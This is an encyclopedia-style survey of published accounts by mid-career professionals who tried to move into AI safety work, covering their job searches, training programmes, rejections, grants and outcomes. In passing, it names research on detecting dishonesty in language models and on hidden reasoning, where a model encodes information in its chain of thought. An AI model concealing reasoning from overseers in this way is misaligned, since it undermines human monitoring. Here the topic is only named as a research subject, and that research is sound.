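# First-person accounts of moving into AI safety in mid-career

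## Who writes these accounts and what they can show

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Since about 2020, people with established careers in other fields, including an urban planner, a school principal and a physicist, have tried to move into it and published accounts of how it went. "Mid-career" here loosely means being in their thirties or older, or having roughly ten or more years of other work experience. Some found jobs or won research grants, while others gave up or are still looking.

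The best-known work in AI safety is research. Technical researchers test AI models for dangerous behaviour, study how they work internally, and look for ways to make them do what people intend (the problem of alignment). The field also includes a good deal of other work. Weronika Żurek counts legal research, lobbying and writing internal rules at AI companies as policy work in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring in the field. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll and recruitment. Field-builders bring people into the field and train or place them, and a few dozen grantmakers decide which projects get money.

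Most of the accounts below come from generalists, the field's term for people whose skills are in operations, management, communications or similar work. Żurek writes that organisations can often hire a finance or legal specialist from outside the field, but for programme management they usually want someone with context, meaning knowledge of AI safety's ideas, organisations, people and vocabulary. The authors spent much of their time trying to acquire this context.

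### The two forums

Most of the accounts appeared on the EA Forum or LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion board of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. LessWrong is a discussion board about reasoning and AI where many alignment researchers post their work. Steven Byrnes, the physicist, used LessWrong to announce a one-year grant for full-time safety research. He later wrote on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, that he could not have entered the field without LessWrong and its sister site.

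People on the EA Forum were already in the habit of writing up their personal experiments. Möhn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, described a four-year attempt to become a researcher and placed it among posts of the type "I did X, and here's how it went". The Forum's staff also ask for career stories, and held Career Conversations Weeks in September 2023 and July 2025. In 2025 they remarked that the movement "skews pretty young" and invited people with decades of work experience to write. That remark prompted Gruban (2025), in *From rave websites to AI risk*, to write about the lessons of thirty years in start-ups, banking and a yarn company. The invitation also covered failed job searches, but only under the heading of life after university, and not for people in mid-career.

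Some authors had a more practical reason to publish. Moneer (2025), in *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, lists writing about his search among the fifteen, partly because it showed his commitment. Karim Abdul Aal, a job-seeker with a background in talent and organisations, says in his forum profile that he joined both sites because he wanted to bring more than his résumé. Such posts are sincere records, but they are also part of a job application, so their authors have reason to be polite about employers. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety*, is franker than most about her purpose, which was to point out the painful parts of the process.

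### The steps of a search

People looking for work in AI safety usually start with an introductory course. BlueDot Impact runs free ones, in which participants read set texts, discuss them in small groups with a facilitator, and often finish with their own project. It also gives career transition grants, which support people while they study, explore or look for work in the field.

Career advice tends to come next. 80,000 Hours offers one-off advice calls and runs a widely used job board. Successif advises experienced professionals who want to work on AI risk, and supports them for longer than a single call. High Impact Professionals runs a six-week programme in which experienced professionals plan their career moves as a group.

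People then go to conferences, mainly EA Global and its regional EAGx versions, where they arrange one-on-ones, conversations of 20 to 30 minutes with someone who works in the field or wants to. These often lead to volunteering, such as sitting on an advisory board, consulting unpaid for a few weeks, or working part-time in operations at a new research group. Next, they apply formally for jobs. An employer who likes an application may set a work test, a sample task that is sometimes paid, and then hold interviews or offer a work trial, in which the applicant does the job itself for a short time.

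Hardly anyone makes this move one step at a time. Moneer applied for jobs, studied, met people and did small projects all in the same year. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025), Jim Chapman, the urban planner, describes activities that overlapped throughout.

Fellowships are another way in for would-be researchers. Applications to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers under mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* compares the program's admission rate with Harvard's. Żurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. These fellowships also select for research skill, so they are of little use to a generalist.

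Experienced people have had fewer entry routes designed for them than people early in their careers. In an older EA Forum thread, *We need 40,000h or maybe even 20,000h*, Martyna, a senior user experience designer, wrote that she had found 80,000 Hours two decades too late. One commenter guessed that its staff preferred people early in their careers because their plans and views were easier to change. A co-founder of High Impact Professionals replied that he occasionally took calls from mid-career people, though they were not his organisation's focus. The organisation has since changed its focus, as its six-week programme shows. But *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* still names only one entry programme designed for mid-career professionals, the Lateral Workshop, and says it is unclear whether it will run again.

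### The accounts

The table sets out eight of the stories. Frances Lorenz wrote Cameron Holmes's story for the 2025 Career Conversations Week, as a profile based on an interview, as Holmes (2025) notes in *About my Job*. Adam Shai's is a short LessWrong post about leaving neuroscience. MATS lists him as a mentor and gives his current position.

| Author | Earlier occupation | Role sought | Outcome | Written |
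|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Urban planning consultant | Operations, or founding an organisation | Operations Director at MATS, June 2025 | March 2025, updated after June |
| Moneer | School principal, then evaluation consultant | Non-technical roles | Adviser at Successif, July 2025 | 2025 |
| Holmes (profile by Lorenz) | Product manager in financial technology | A stable salaried post | Research manager at MATS, January 2025 | July 2025 |
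| Gruban | Founder, banker, yarn retailer | Full-time work with social impact | Co-director of EA Germany, then chief operating officer of Successif | July 2025 |
| Byrnes | Physicist | Independent research | One-year research grant | 2021 |
| Shai | Experimental neuroscientist | Technical research | Co-founded Simplex, where he leads research | About a year after the move |
| Möhn | — | Alignment research | Gave up after four years | March 2020 |
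| Marais | Freelance web designer and developer | Generalist roles | Still looking | June 2026 |

Holmes has since moved again, to the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, according to his forum profile. As of 2026, Byrnes's LessWrong profile lists him as a research fellow at Astera.

Many of the writers do not state their age. Chapman says he was 57 in 2023, but Gruban says only that his career began in 1994, and Holmes's forum profile gives only a range of 6 to 15 years' work. The accounts therefore cannot show whether age itself counts against an applicant.

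### Who is missing

Six of the eight ended up with a job or a grant, but that isn't a reliable success rate, because people who get in have good news to share and often a new employer who welcomes the publicity. Chapman's update, for example, mentions that MATS is hiring. People who drift back to their old field after a year of rejections mostly say nothing, and Möhn is unusual in having written at length about stopping. There is no count of those who tried, or even a good count of those who succeeded. Żurek could find no reliable estimate of how many people work full-time on AI safety in 2026, and the last one she trusted dates from 2023.

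The four people in the table who moved into management, advice or operations (Chapman, Moneer, Holmes and Gruban) all took jobs at MATS or Successif, which both exist to bring people into the field. For such an employer, having changed careers yourself is close to a qualification. It may count for much less at a think tank that needs a finance director. The four also now have a professional interest in encouraging new applicants, which doesn't make their figures wrong but probably biases their advice.

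Moneer is the most candid about this. After a reader asked whether there was a more direct route than his, he added a list of three biases he thought likely in his post. One is hindsight bias, because now that he knows the outcome, the path looks more logical than it felt at the time. Another is survivorship bias, since he may overrate tactics that other people tried without success. The last is self-serving bias, the temptation to credit his strategy and hard work over timing, privilege and luck.

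An earlier post, *To the Bat Mobile!! My Mid-Career Transition into AI Safety*, which he wrote while still searching, provides a limited check on his hindsight. The roles he thought matched his skills were operations manager, people operations, head of people and culture, and talent specialist. He did not list adviser. He later wrote that he recognised talent development as a category of work for him only after volunteering to run a course for other career changers. He numbered the fifteen steps after getting his present job, which makes them look like a route to it.

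Chapman's post has a similar safeguard, since he published the first version in March 2025, before he had an offer, and kept it below the update. He doubts that every step was necessary, but neither he nor a reader can tell which ones were, because he did dozens of things and then got one job.

The accounts are more reliable on details their writers recorded at the time than on explanations. A count of applications, a number of hours or a fee for a work test depends little on how the career move turned out. A single case is also enough to prove that something can happen.

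### What the training programmes know

Chapman, Moneer and Holmes all took BlueDot courses and found them useful. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) tried to check such impressions by auditing what 17 programmes, including BlueDot Impact and MATS, had published about their results. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes.

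None of the 17 programs had published a comparison group, followed up the applicants it had rejected, or fixed its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, two printed caveats beside their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. MATS was among the more open programs, but 30% of its surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters suspects that most people that keen would have entered the field anyway.

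She argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have got there without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. None of the 17 had published anything on the second condition. The people who wrote the accounts can't judge it either, since they never see who came second for their job. The audit did not include Successif or High Impact Professionals, the advice services that several of them praise most warmly.

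Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to test whether these programmes lead people into AI safety work. It compares applicants who scored just above a programme's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it (a regression discontinuity design). The two groups should be nearly alike, so if many more of the first group are working full-time on AI safety eighteen months later, the programme probably made the difference. Cohorts are small, from about a dozen people to 60 in her examples, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

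Ryan Kidd of MATS objected in the comments that his programme aims to get strong people into the field sooner, including some who would have arrived anyway. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder, had studied MATS in detail but had not published the results. A commenter who selects applicants for ML4Good, another training programme, said its staff run each course mainly for the best three participants, and that a comparison at the cutoff provides no evidence about them. Another commenter had raised a similar worry about a few people producing most of the impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also among the most likely to have found a job in the field unaided. That seems right about whether they enter the field, but less so about how much they achieve there. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, published its own assessment after reading the audit.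 That assessment has no comparison group either, but the staff say they will aim for one with their next cohort.

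## Moves into operations, advising and research management

Of the four people who moved into management, advice or operations, Jim Chapman kept the fullest records. He has degrees in mechanical and civil engineering and had spent 20 years as a managing principal of an urban planning consultancy. In 2023 he was 57, could retire within a year, and hadn't applied for a job since 1994. His son had told him about effective altruism and AI risk the year before. He writes in *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* that he was "getting tired of just being concerned". He became Operations Director of MATS on 3 June 2025.

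### Where Chapman's hours went

Chapman spent about 740 hours on his career change from late 2023 to December 2024, or roughly 12 hours a week, while still working a reduced load at his firm. The table gives his breakdown of that time, with his percentages converted into rough hours.

| Activity | Number | Share of time | Hours (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career coaching | 5 | 11% | 80 |
| Courses | 3 | 16% | 120 |
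| EA conferences | 4 | 9% | 65 |
| One-on-ones | 136 | 9% | 65 |
| Podcasts | 100 | 17% | 125 |
| Research papers | 12 | 2% | 15 |
| Video lectures | 15 | 4% | 30 |
| Job applications | 21 | 11% | 80 |
| Start-up incubator | 1 | 10% | 75 |
| Contract work | 3 | 11% | 80 |

He spent only about 80 hours applying for jobs, or four hours per application, and twice as long reading, watching and listening on his own. He still calls that kind of study essential, but concluded that it would never get him a job or a recommendation, and that he should look for quick, low-effort tests that put him in touch with people.

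He also assumed that little of his experience would count, because the subject was so new to him, and he did not realise until around April 2024 that he should look at generalist jobs. Of the 21 applications in the table, 19 were for senior posts such as chief of staff or head of operations. The other two were for analyst jobs at philanthropic organisations.

### Fifty rejections

In a March 2025 post, Chapman counted 21 job applications in 2024, but after he got the job he put the number at 24, without explaining the change. The later figure fits his other totals better, because he made 27 more applications in the first four months of 2025, for a total of 51, and he reports 50 rejections and one job. In 2025 he applied for more than a third of the 73 openings he looked at, compared with about a fifth of nearly 120 the year before, so he had become either less choosy or better at spotting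 suitable openings.

Employers paid him for most of the work tests. In 2024 he did five, four of them paid, and earned $540 for nine hours. In early 2025 he did seven, which took 27 hours and earned him $1,510. In both years he did about one test for every four applications, but the number of interviews rose from a single recorded one in 2024 to eight, with five organisations, in early 2025. The numbers are small, but he seems to have been getting further with interested employers rather than interesting a larger share of them.

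Three employers told him that 372 people had applied to be operations manager, 130 to be chief of staff and 170 to be operations lead. He was one of about 20 applicants for the operations lead job who reached the work test. He found the totals disheartening but not surprising, since many of the people he met at conferences were also looking for jobs.

The most useful rejection came from Cillian Crosson, who runs the Tarbell Fellowship, a programme for journalists. Crosson listed what the candidates who got through had in common, mostly ordinary operations skills. They had led complex projects with little oversight. They noticed that the three set tasks would not fit into the time allowed and chose which to do first. They caught most of the major errors in one of the tasks and understood the visa rules for a foreign student. They were also dedicated to the mission, which often meant they had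 a record of working to reduce risks from advanced AI.

### What the odds look like

If each of Chapman's 51 applications had an independent 1-in-200 chance of success, which is roughly what the three applicant numbers imply for someone picked at random, the chance that all 51 would fail was (199/200)^51, or about 77%. He would have needed 139 applications for an even chance of at least one offer. On these assumptions, a long run of rejections like his 50 is the normal result and hardly evidence that something is wrong with the applicant.

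Applicants are not interchangeable. Suppose instead that only 50 of the 200 applicants for each job are credible, and that those 50 are equally likely to get the offer. Each of them then has a 1-in-50 chance per application and a 64% chance of at least one offer in 51 applications, while the other 150 have no chance however many applications they send.

Applicants can't easily tell which group they are in. Even a credible applicant would have about a two-in-three chance of failing in all of the first 21 attempts. Reaching the last 20 out of 170 was much better evidence about Chapman's prospects than any of his rejections. The calculation also treats his last application as no better than his first, which was probably untrue by 2025.

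### From a conference to a job

Chapman's route to MATS began when Irina Gueorguiev, an adviser at Successif, recommended that he go to EA Global in London in 2024. He says he wouldn't have gone otherwise. There he attended a dinner given by Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations and was about to run its first incubator. He had been hoping to find an existing job, but as his search dragged on he applied to the incubator, somewhat reluctantly. He was among the 10% or so accepted from roughly 250 applicants.

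During the five-week programme in November 2024, he met ten researchers who wanted to found something. One paid him to help with a US government filing. He kept working with another group, Cadenza Labs, which studies how to detect dishonesty in language models. For six months he was its unpaid, part-time chief operating officer, and mostly wrote funding proposals. Walter Laurito of Cadenza, a former MATS scholar, suggested that he stay on for a week after a conference in the Bay Area so they could all work in the same place. They worked at FAR Labs and Lighthaven, which turned out to be the two sites where MATS operates.

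He applied unsuccessfully to be head of operations at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Global conferences, but it hired him on contract to draw up its first operations budget.

He drew on all of this when he applied to MATS. Three of his references came from the previous year's activities (one from the budget work and two from the incubator), and only one came from his planning career. Before the interview he asked nine of his new contacts for advice. Through them he reached three people with links to MATS, one of whom was applying for the same job. MATS's two executive directors knew or had heard of every new group on his résumé.

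Looking back, Chapman noticed that he already had the skills he was "selling" to MATS before he thought of changing career. Two years of effort had not improved them much, but he now knew more about the field's language, history and organisations, and more people in it knew him.

It is hard to tell from his story which of these mattered more, because he acquired them together. Being known may have counted for a lot. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a 2026 guide to senior management and operations jobs in the field, outsiders have few ways to demonstrate good judgement about AI safety, so employers often find candidates through trusted referrals and meetings at conferences. Several hiring managers also told 80,000 Hours that contract work was an underused and low-risk way in, since the employer gets to see what someone can do. Chapman's contract and volunteer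 work let employers see what he could do, and probably helped him more than the 100 podcasts.

### Should he have given money instead?

Some readers doubted that Chapman should be looking for a job at all. A commenter called kevinj wrote under his post that a 57-year-old with decades of industry knowledge seemed a perfect candidate for earning to give, which means staying in a paid career and donating much of the income. Another commenter defended Chapman, pointing out that he had been ready to retire and had changed his mind only because he was worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) and wanted to do something about it. The commenter added that Chapman seemed to be a doer and that the movement was short of people with long leadership experience.

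kevinj agreed that many organisations could use him, but still thought that donating would do more good than searching "year upon year" with odds that fell as he got older. Chapman conceded most of this. Giving might well have more impact, and sooner, he replied, but he was somewhat burnt out in his old job, wanted to be personally involved, and did not "seem ready to be fully rational or selfless".

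He had the MATS job about three months after publishing the post, so the forecast of an endless search was wrong in his case. But kevinj's main point, that Chapman could have put off retirement and given the money away, still holds. Whether this would have done more good depends on how much he could have given and how good MATS's second choice was. He doesn't state his income, and only MATS could assess its second choice. His defender's argument about motive is stronger, since a tired consultant who is free to retire is unlikely to keep working for years just to donate. Chapman did give away $8,000, split equally among eight organisations, which was about four times what he had earned from work tests.

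### Moneer's year off

Moneer was a school principal in Abu Dhabi for ten years and then worked in evaluation in London. He took a self-funded sabbatical and spent about a year working full-time on his move into AI safety. In *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background to Transition*, he counts more than 170 actions (about three a week), such as applications, calls and events. He logged each one as red if the opportunity had closed, amber if it was still pending and green if it had opened, partly because the small sense of progress kept him going.

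He spent about 40% of his time on applications and work tests, and 20% each on study, on meeting people, and on small projects and unpaid consulting. Sorted the same way, Chapman's hours for 2024 show nearly the same shares for meeting people (about 18%) and projects (21%). But Chapman spent about half of his time on study and coaching, and only 11% on applications. Both men got jobs, so neither balance between study and applications looks essential.

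The action that led most directly to Moneer's job at Successif was co-hosting a meetup unrelated to AI. The meetup, held at EAGxBerlin in September 2024, was about conflict and difficult conversations, a long-standing interest of his. One of his co-hosts, Simon Haberfellner, later became his career adviser at Successif and referred him to the job. Another co-host, Adam Tury, is now a colleague.

His unpaid work mostly used skills he already had. He reviewed two organisations' plans for how their activities would lead to results, and one of them, High Impact Medicine, put him on its advisory board although he had no medical background. He also mentored the director of an AI safety organisation every week, as he had once coached school staff. The mentoring led to a seat on another advisory board and gave him confidence for his final job interview.

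A reader complained to Moneer that you need experience in the field to get your first job in it. Moneer replied that the jobs on his own CV were "school principal" and "consultant", so he had added his courses and the number of conversations, unpaid projects and events he had done. He thought this "substituted" for formal experience. It may have, but the job he took came through someone who already knew him, so his case is weak evidence of how a stranger would judge the list.

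He turned down two other openings. Ambitious Impact, which helps people found charities, approached him about starting an Islamic giving organisation, but he thought a start-up was too uncertain and he needed stable work fairly soon. In June 2025 an AI governance think tank offered him a post as research manager, but he and the think tank agreed that it wasn't the right match because of work-life balance. He accepted the Successif job in July.

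### Holmes, with a job and two children

Cameron Holmes made the move without taking a year off. He had studied aerospace engineering, could not find a job in Britain's small space industry, and spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance, eventually leading a team. He had two young daughters and a full-time job, so he took a BlueDot course in the evenings. His wife was not especially interested in effective altruism but supported him throughout. The move took 18 months and felt to him "like a marathon". At one point he had applied for ten things without getting an interview.

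Before he moved, he and his wife agreed on the minimum income and job security the family needed. He then took a substantial pay cut, but his new salary still met that minimum. The need for security ruled out short contracts and jobs that depended on grants. This excluded a good part of the field, including the one-year research grants that other people have used to get started. In January 2025 he became a research manager at MATS in London. He has found that he has more free time than before, because the AI safety work he used to do in the evenings is now his job.

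A research manager at MATS supports the programme's trainees, called scholars, while a mentor supervises their research. *About my Job* describes weekly meetings of about half an hour in which Holmes reviewed results with the scholar, planned the next experiments, set goals and asked how the scholar was coping. He also commented on drafts and helped with job applications. He had to make an effort to push back on weak plans, because too much support early in a project can leave a scholar running uninformative experiments.

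MATS staff sometimes describe their strengths by dividing 15 points among the four main parts of the role. Holmes gave himself six for managing people, four for supervising research, three for managing projects and two for life coaching. A product manager might already be good at all of these except supervising research, and the other three account for 11 of his points. Shortly before leaving finance, he had also helped to run an internship programme similar to his work at MATS. He writes that research managers often don't need deep technical knowledge, but they do need to see where each project fits into the wider field and to want to follow new work.

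MATS has also been keen to fill this job. Another of its research managers writes in *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* that people who can do it are "in high demand at the moment". Holmes's ten failures and eventual success may therefore have depended as much on which jobs he applied for as on how much he had learned in between.

### What carried over, and who could afford the search

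Patrick Gruban's first start-up grew to over 100 employees but later failed. He ran a yarn company for 13 years before moving into full-time social impact work in 2022. He found that most of his big opportunities came through loose acquaintances and chance rather than formal applications. He volunteered in several positions before applying for jobs in effective altruism, much as he and his wife had made a sample product before going into the yarn business.

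He has also rented the same flat for 20 years and kept his fixed costs well below his income, which later let him accept a lower salary. The other three had some cushion as well. Chapman had part-time work, savings, a supportive family and no deadline. Moneer could go about a year without a salary. Holmes kept his salary until he had an offer, but gave up his evenings. None of the four says how much income he lost by moving, so someone with less money can't work out from their accounts how long a search they could afford.

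None of them now works on the subject of his old career. MATS didn't need expertise in urban planning or capital markets, and Successif didn't need expertise in yarn, but they could still use experience of managing people, running organisations, teaching and coaching. This is encouraging for managers from almost any industry, but less so for specialists who have never managed anyone.

All four may have ended up in field-building because courses, career advisers and incubators are the parts of AI safety that are open to outsiders, so that is where newcomers first get to know people and become known. Successif advised both Chapman and Moneer, and later hired Moneer. Chapman had spent months working with a former MATS scholar before applying to MATS.

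The four accounts are also not fully independent of one another. Chapman and Holmes both joined MATS. Gruban is chief operating officer at Moneer's employer and gave him feedback on his post before it was published. The accounts provide good evidence about how two employers hired in 2025, but much weaker evidence about research groups or think tanks. The governance think tank's offer to Moneer is the best evidence that such skills are wanted elsewhere. Holmes's later move to the AI Security Institute, again as a research manager, is weaker evidence because he had already worked at MATS and was no longer an outsider.

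## Moves into technical research

Employers can judge managers by their work in other fields, but aspiring researchers usually have to produce some AI safety research before anyone will pay for more of it. That takes months or years, which someone has to fund. The four main accounts below describe moves that began before 2025, when fewer people were competing for places and grants, so they are more useful as history than as a guide to the current odds of success.

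### Byrnes and the hobby route

Steven Byrnes earned a physics doctorate at Berkeley, did postdoctoral research at Harvard, and in 2015 joined Draper, a non-profit research and development laboratory in the Boston area. In 2019 he took up AI safety, the fifth in a series of intense hobbies that each lasted years. He had a full-time job and two young children, so he read and wrote LessWrong posts in his spare time.

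This frustrated him, and he looked for ways to make AI safety his job straight away. His living costs were high and he didn't want to leave Boston, which counted against the existing jobs and a return to graduate school. He thought of talking his way onto a colleagues' project about uncertainty in machine learning, because it was at least slightly relevant, but dropped the idea and is glad he did. Instead he taught himself neuroscience and blogged about what it might imply for AI. In 2021 a sponsor offered to pay him for a year of full-time work. Byrnes wrote that the grant came "out of the blue", and thanked Beth Barnes, who was funding several researchers at the time, and the donor lottery of the Centre for Effective Altruism. (In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a randomly drawn winner decides where all the money goes.)

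He later argued from this experience that someone looking for a job in AI safety needs a problem that is important and that somebody will pay them to work on now, and that trying to satisfy both conditions means compromising on both. A hobbyist has less time and no budget, which he calls the "heavy artillery" of a job. But he thinks hobbies have "better aim", because a hobbyist only has to care about importance and can drop a project when a better one turns up. He suggests finding a pleasant job with reasonable hours, working out a plan for AI safety in the free time it leaves, and applying for money once the plan is ready. He admits that this approach is terrible in some ways.

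His evidence comes mostly from his own life. As a doctoral student he worked in four laboratories in the hope of improving solar cells, and he thinks his official projects almost entirely failed to do so. The small contributions he is confident about came from things he did in his free time without telling his supervisor. Later, when Draper had him working on laser sensors for self-driving cars, which he cared about, he thought about sensors in the shower, and he noticed that his hobby, AI safety work, slowed down. It sped up when he was on military navigation, which he cared about much less. He advises finding an invigorating job, but a slightly dull one seems to have served him better.

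Byrnes also urged people to abandon unpromising side projects, citing his own 15 years of building up physics expertise "that is now completely irrelevant for my life". A commenter replied that the field has too few people who think like physicists and undervalues them. They may both be right. Byrnes no longer needs optics, but he spent much of those 15 years doing research, and much of research is learning an unfamiliar subject well enough to find an open question in it. He had also won the US mathematics and physics olympiads at school, so other hobbyists are unlikely to get as far in two years of spare evenings.

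A software engineer about two years out of engineering school had tried doing research as a hobby and failed. The engineer chose a paper, planned a short LessWrong article extending it, and talked regularly with an alignment researcher. But the job left little time and less energy, and the article never appeared. The paper also turned out not to be centrally about AI safety. That is a problem for Byrnes's argument, because being free to choose a problem only helps you choose a better one if you can tell which problems are good. Another commenter thought that judging this takes a mentor, unusual luck, unusual talent or several years of study.

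The engineer then negotiated a raise, lived cheaply and saved enough to resign and try research full time. The engineer still recommended trying it as a hobby first, and thought that anyone who found that didn't work should save enough for at least three months without pay. Six months would probably be enough, and the engineer saw no point in saving for more than twelve. Six months without pay is much harder to afford for someone with a family to support. An early retiree in the same discussion said that people have the least time for such projects when the demands of children and career peak, which for many people is mid-career.

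Byrnes has worked on AI safety full time ever since. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he thanks the Astera Institute for supporting him since August 2022. He studies how to give good motives to AI that would learn the way the human brain does. Nobody has built such an AI yet, and he thinks the field badly neglects the possibility that someone will. Few employers would have given a newcomer that subject, which is some support for his claim about aim. But he compares his 2025 research to wading through waist-deep mud, and says he found neuroscience much more immediately satisfying.

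### Shai's late start

In *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*, Adam Shai looks back on his first year after leaving experimental neuroscience entirely. He had been set on becoming a professor through much of his twenties and thirties, and still thought of himself as a neuroscientist. He didn't know whether he could succeed in a different field or support his family. He now wishes he had moved sooner, as the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had suggested. Someone who had made the same switch in 2015 replied that it had been hard for them too, partly because they had to explain to the people in their life why they now cared about AI.

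Shai calls himself extremely lucky to have had the support of PIBBSS, an organisation that helps researchers from other disciplines move into AI safety. He had made the move by September 2024, when Filan (2024) interviewed him and Paul Riechers as co-founders of a new organisation, Simplex, in the podcast episode *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. They use computational mechanics, a branch of physics about predicting random processes, to study what goes on inside neural networks. Mahalingam (2025) reports in *Understanding intelligence* that by August 2025 Simplex had a grant from Astera, the institute that supports Byrnes.

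MATS describes Shai as having spent over ten years investigating how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. He now asks a similar question about artificial networks, and he seems to have kept more of his old expertise than the other people in this section.

His regret about waiting is understandable, but the move worked for him. Others who waited also regret it. In *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus describes planning since 2015 to work on AI, taking a computer science degree for that purpose, and then going into cybersecurity to get established and earn money first. Prometheus thought there was "all the time in the world", but quit in autumn 2022 and accepted a grant. These regrets are evidence that people put off leaving longer than they need to. They are weak evidence of how leaving turns out on average, since a neuroscientist who gave up a post at Stanford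 and then failed would probably regret leaving.

### Artyom K's six-month plan

Artyom K, a software developer with more than 15 years' experience, first considered AI safety in 2018 but doubted that he was suited to it. At the start of 2022 he decided to become a research engineer, someone who builds and runs a research team's experiments. He gave himself six months and hoped to be working at an AI laboratory by the end of the year. More than three years later, when he wrote a list of his mistakes for the EA Forum's *Career Conversations Week 2025*, he still described himself as in transition and reported no laboratory job.

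Events outside his plan caused some of the delay. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and he emigrated that summer. His profile lists his location as Istanbul and, before that, Saint Petersburg. He had support from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and a stipend for completing a machine learning safety bootcamp, but neither provided a stable income, and he finished the bootcamp still unsure whether the work suited him.

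He blames himself for spending too much of that year on theory. He worked through a long reading list and took notes, although he was clearly better suited to practical engineering and read English too slowly for that much material. He thinks a researcher needs to read 200 to 300 words a minute.

In 2023 he spent 453 hours on one project that began at AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which small teams do research together. The project took 10 to 12 months, at about ten hours a week. A workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the resulting paper. He still thinks the team should have stopped when the camp ended and published what it had, because the extra months didn't improve the results.

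Bounties from the UK's AI Security Institute for tests of AI models worked best for him and were much quicker. He spent a few hours on each of two applications. The institute accepted both, later postponed one, and paid him for the other after about three weeks of work. He rates this above taking part in MATS or in ARENA, a practical engineering course that took him more than 40 hours a week. He concludes that newcomers should do many projects of one or two months each, get experienced researchers to approve them first, and find a speciality. His own is hidden reasoning, in which a model encodes information in its written chain of thought.

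His first piece of advice is still to find a structured programme such as MATS and try to be one of the best people in it. He may think the programmes made the bounty possible, but he doesn't argue for this. The bounty also called for building working software to a specification, which he already knew how to do after fifteen years of programming. That experience had helped him little with reading lists.

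On Manifund, where he goes by Karpov, he now says he works as a research engineer in AI safety but does not name an employer. He credits Apart Research, which supports newcomers' projects, with helping on work that three workshops accepted. He seems to have got roughly the job he wanted, though several years late and perhaps not at a laboratory.

### Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn finished his bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 and may have been under thirty when he gave up, so this report includes him as a comparison rather than a mid-career case. He recorded his finances and mistakes more fully than the others did, and he had a problem common among experienced programmers.

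In 2016 Möhn was an unpaid research student at Kagoshima University in southern Japan, living on savings that would run out some time after March 2017. He asked LessWrong readers how he could go on. He had just missed a place on a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and for family reasons he could only work remotely or in Kagoshima. One reader took this as a sign that he wasn't as committed as he claimed. Möhn answered that he knew he would do more good without such preferences.

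Möhn took part-time work from 2017 and wrote software to impress possible employers, including the research organisation Ought, which turned him down. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had set a budget of $5,000 a month, which had to cover his social insurance and savings for gaps between grants. The EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund then rejected his applications. AI Safety Camp offered him a place in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May 2020. He announced that he was leaving that March.

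Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* includes a diagram showing how an independent researcher's needs depend on one another. Funding gives the researcher time to produce results and build relationships, but funders want to see both before they pay. Möhn lacked nearly all of these. He lived far from the research centres and rarely met anyone who could vouch for him. He thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about writing good software and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which he judged to matter more.

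He decided his biggest mistake was pursuing results and jobs from the beginning. Each application took him up to a week (Chapman's took about four hours), and he was learning the basics of machine learning for the third time when his money ran out. He thought that if he had spent 2016 to 2018 studying, he could have produced results much faster once he had a grant. He later added that he should have stayed in one area instead of starting from scratch with every project. He also wanted a patient mentor with time for a weekly call, but still didn't know how to find one.

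A commenter suggested that Möhn could have worked as a machine learning engineer at any company for a year or two and then joined a safety team. This would have solved the money problem and some of the knowledge problem. Möhn agreed and said he had thought of the same thing himself, "only four years late". By then the pandemic had begun and he didn't want to risk his income, so he looked for a software engineering job as soon as possible. He wrote that he was lucky enough to find a high-impact one.

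Within a year of leaving research, Möhn was coordinating applications for AI Safety Camp. More recently, Ashgro, which does the accounting, grant management and personnel work for AI safety projects, advertised for an operations associate who would report to a manager named Richard. This is almost certainly Möhn, since his LessWrong page includes a line from the same advertisement. When he left research, he had listed operations and probably management among the things he found fun. He appears to have got into AI safety after all, by a route closer to Chapman's than to Byrnes's.

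### Quitting first

Byrnes had published about two years of work before anyone paid him, whereas Möhn spent much of his funded time learning what he needed. That difference probably mattered more than the length of either grant. It may also explain why research experience was more useful than programming experience in these cases. Byrnes and Shai already knew how to choose a question and pursue it for months, while Artyom K and Möhn had to learn this at their own or a funder's expense.

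None of the four simply tells readers to resign. Byrnes recommends keeping a job until you have a plan. Shai wishes he had left earlier, but he had the support of an organisation when he left. Artyom K's advice is about programmes and small projects. Möhn came to think he should have studied for longer or taken a related job.

More recent advice is also cautious. When a particle physicist asked on LessWrong about moving into the field, an experienced commenter strongly recommended keeping a current income because funding was so poor. The commenter added that grants are short, so people who live on them need visible results quickly and drift towards problems that will produce them. This is what went wrong for Möhn. The commenter's advice supports Byrnes's argument for hobbies, and the commenter sent the physicist Byrnes's post. Holmes, who had a family to support, had avoided grant-funded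 work.

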